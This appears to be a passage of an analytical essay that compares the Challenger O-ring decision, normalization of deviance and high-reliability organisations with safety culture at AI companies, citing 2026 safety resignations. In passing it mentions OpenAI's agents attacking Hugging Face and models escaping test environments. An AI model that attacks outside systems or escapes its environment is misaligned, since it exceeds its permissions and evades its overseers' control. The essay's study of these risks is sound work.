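Thiokol also had evidence that equal drops in temperature could have very unequal effects on the rings. In a laboratory test in 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The ring was therefore out of contact at least 250 times as long at 50°F as at 75°F.

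The Presidential Commission recounts that in a telephone conference the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against it. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he could not. Another participant pointed out that soot had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F.

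Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. Lund later testified that the company had ended up trying to prove the motor would fail, when it normally had to prove the motor was ready. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

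The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage and had seen no pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern for field joints became clear. The table uses the Commission's flight record and leaves out one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with field-joint or nozzle-joint damage |
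|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with field-joint damage would be about 1 in 250. All four came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure, which could explain part of the pattern, but the chance is still only about 1 in 90 among flights after that change. Including nozzle-joint damage makes the pattern much weaker, with a probability of about 1 in 9. The data could have supported Boisjoly's argument that night, but only if somebody had looked at the field joints alone and included the flights without damage.

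### Mistake or misconduct

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". She examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three followed NASA's rules. For example, according to Aerossurance, the Commission had treated NASA's waivers as reckless, when waiving a requirement was a formal procedure.

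Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found that part of the shuttle was not performing as designed, analysed the problem and decided that the risk was acceptable. That decision became the standard for judging the next case. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. She also blamed pressure to keep to the schedule, which staff had come to see as a normal part of the job, and an organizational structure that kept people from seeing all the evidence together.

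According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly risked lives. The Commission's evidence makes it hard to accept fully that nobody broke the rules. NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and Marshall apparently did not report the O-ring constraint.

Not everyone accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that a field joint could fail and kill the crew. Robert Ebeling, who managed another part of the motor, told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. So it mattered who had the power to act on a warning, as well as what most people considered normal. But even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions, by which he meant conditions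 the shuttle had already experienced. That partly supports Vaughan, because it suggests the strongest critic of the launch also used past flights as his baseline.

Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, criticise the habit of attributing the accident to a single cause, such as the normalization of deviance. They prefer methods that analyse how the parts of a system affect one another. The flight record partly supports them, since the leak test, the putty, the cold and the reporting rules all contributed.

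The management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken had offered another explanation in 1988. They argued that repeated success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed, so an organisation starts to treat its safety margin as waste. Engineers tend to add margin and managers tend to remove it to save time or money, and together they fine-tune the system until something breaks. Suppose a part starts out three times as strong as it needs to be, and managers cut 5% of its remaining strength after every success. Each cut is small and follows a longer record of success than the last, but after 22 successes the part is too weak.

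Fine-tuning is also how engineers learn to build things cheaply and well, so they cannot use the theory to predict which cut will go too far. After an accident, investigators can easily find a margin that somebody trimmed, but nobody investigates the many organisations that trimmed theirs and had no accident. The theory also fits the O-rings imperfectly. NASA discovered that the seals were already weaker than it had thought and widened its definition of acceptable damage to match, but it did not set out to weaken them.

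For AI companies, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If Starbuck and Milliken are right, a company should set its safety margins in advance and make them hard to change after a run of good results. If Vaughan is right, that may not be enough, because competent people can follow every rule and still change what the rules mean. The company would also need someone from outside the group to review the same evidence.

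### Organisations that look for small failures

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits that such "high-reliability organisations" share. Staff treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a larger fault, resist simple explanations, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

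In a well-known example from the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they publicly commended the sailor for reporting the mistake. At Thiokol, by contrast, the people who knew most about the seals lost the argument to people who outranked them.

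Critics question how widely these lessons apply. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are almost inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the US nuclear weapons programme, which had seemed very safe, and found many more close calls than outsiders had known about. An organisation may therefore look highly reliable because it has been lucky or secretive. Researchers also chose to study organisations with good safety records, so they can't establish that these organisations' habits caused their success.

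Carriers and power stations also differ from AI companies in that they repeat familiar operations thousands of times, which teaches their staff what normal looks like. NASA held formal reviews before every flight and tracked anomalies, but it focused mostly on damage outside the range of earlier flights. Once a kind of damage had occurred a few times, it no longer counted as unusual. A company that replaces its models every few months has even less time to learn what is normal for any one of them.

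### What people who left AI companies have said

David Robinson made the comparison with nuclear power when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable.

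Robinson's criticism challenges the central premise of OpenAI's case for learning from each release. Gradual progress may make each failure only slightly worse than the last, but if failures keep growing, one will eventually do unacceptable harm. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake could cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, adds that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model that same week because it failed the company's own safety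 tests. NASA, by contrast, never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before the accident. The shelved launch is evidence against Robinson, or at least against the idea that OpenAI never lets a warning stop a launch.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, described a different problem. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

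If Coxon is right, the normalization of deviance describes these researchers poorly, because the engineers in Vaughan's account sincerely believed that the flights were safe enough. Competition would explain the researchers' behaviour better. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Speaking for himself and not for the company, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

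Complaints about safety culture at AI companies go back further. In 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Releases have been frequent since then. Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 OpenAI model updates in the year to February 2026, and five major models from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been ordinary discipline, but they could still make other employees more cautious about raising concerns outside the company.

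This is thin evidence about how AI companies treat warnings. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay, and Robinson and Coxon each describe only what they saw. Companies have their own interests to protect when they reply. The interview study of researchers' forecasts was mainly about where AI is heading, not what happens when someone reports a problem. Vaughan, by comparison, had NASA's and Thiokol's internal documents and the sworn testimony of the people involved. Many hospitals use anonymous surveys to ask staff whether they can report a mistake without being punished and whether managers act on reports. A similar survey at AI companies would be much better evidence than a handful of resignations.

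### Where the comparison holds

AI companies judge new models partly by comparing them with old ones, as Google does between its full tests. This can hide a large cumulative change. Ten updates that each make a model 10% better on some measure compound to a gain of about 160%, although no single comparison looks alarming. Anthropic reduces this problem by comparing each new model with those it has already analysed. NASA had no such fixed reference once it had accepted O-ring erosion, and it loosened its standard as the damage grew.

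Uneventful releases do not prove that there is a safety margin, though they can seem to. A run of them, like the shuttle's first 24 flights, can occur even if each one carries a substantial risk. It is even weaker evidence about the next release, because a more capable model can do harm that the earlier ones could not, just as flights at 53°F and above gave little evidence about a launch at 31°F.

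Anthropic's longer testing interval and unproven safety buffer in 2024 were a milder version of what NASA did. A closer parallel came in February 2026, when the company replaced its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work soon after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached it. This resembles NASA raising the amount of erosion it accepted after finding more of it. But Anthropic made the change publicly and kept a separate rule for the lower level of risk.

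The reversed burden of proof on the night before the launch is perhaps the most useful warning for AI companies. Miles Brundage raised a similar worry about OpenAI's 2025 post. Boisjoly had good reasons for concern but no proof, even though engineers could measure the rubber ring he was worried about in a laboratory. Someone worried about a new model's hidden tendencies will usually have even less evidence, and shortened testing makes this worse by giving staff less time to gather it.

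### Where it breaks down

The O-ring joint's specification was that no hot gas should reach the rings, so any erosion was a departure from the design. An AI model has no comparable specification for most of what it can do, and greater ability is usually what the company wanted. Unwanted behaviour, such as a model escaping from a test environment, is a closer equivalent of erosion. But engineers can't measure a model's remaining safety margin as Thiokol could by cutting pieces out of a ring. These differences make it harder to accuse an AI company of normalizing deviance, and harder for the company to notice if it is doing so.

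Outsiders can see far more of AI companies' rules than they could of NASA's waivers. When Google dropped its fixed testing interval or Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics compared the old and new texts within days or weeks. At NASA, even senior managers didn't know about the launch constraint. But AI companies still decide largely in private how a published rule applies to a particular model.

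The companies' leaders also talk about danger much more openly than NASA's did. The official who approved the 1983 waiver for the seals later recalled that people in the programme considered the boosters among the shuttle's least worrying parts, and Feynman thought that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Amodei and Altman have publicly supported slowing down. Their openness makes a warning less likely to shock anyone, but the warning may still not stop a launch, because a manager who already expects some risk of catastrophe may find it easier to accept a little more.
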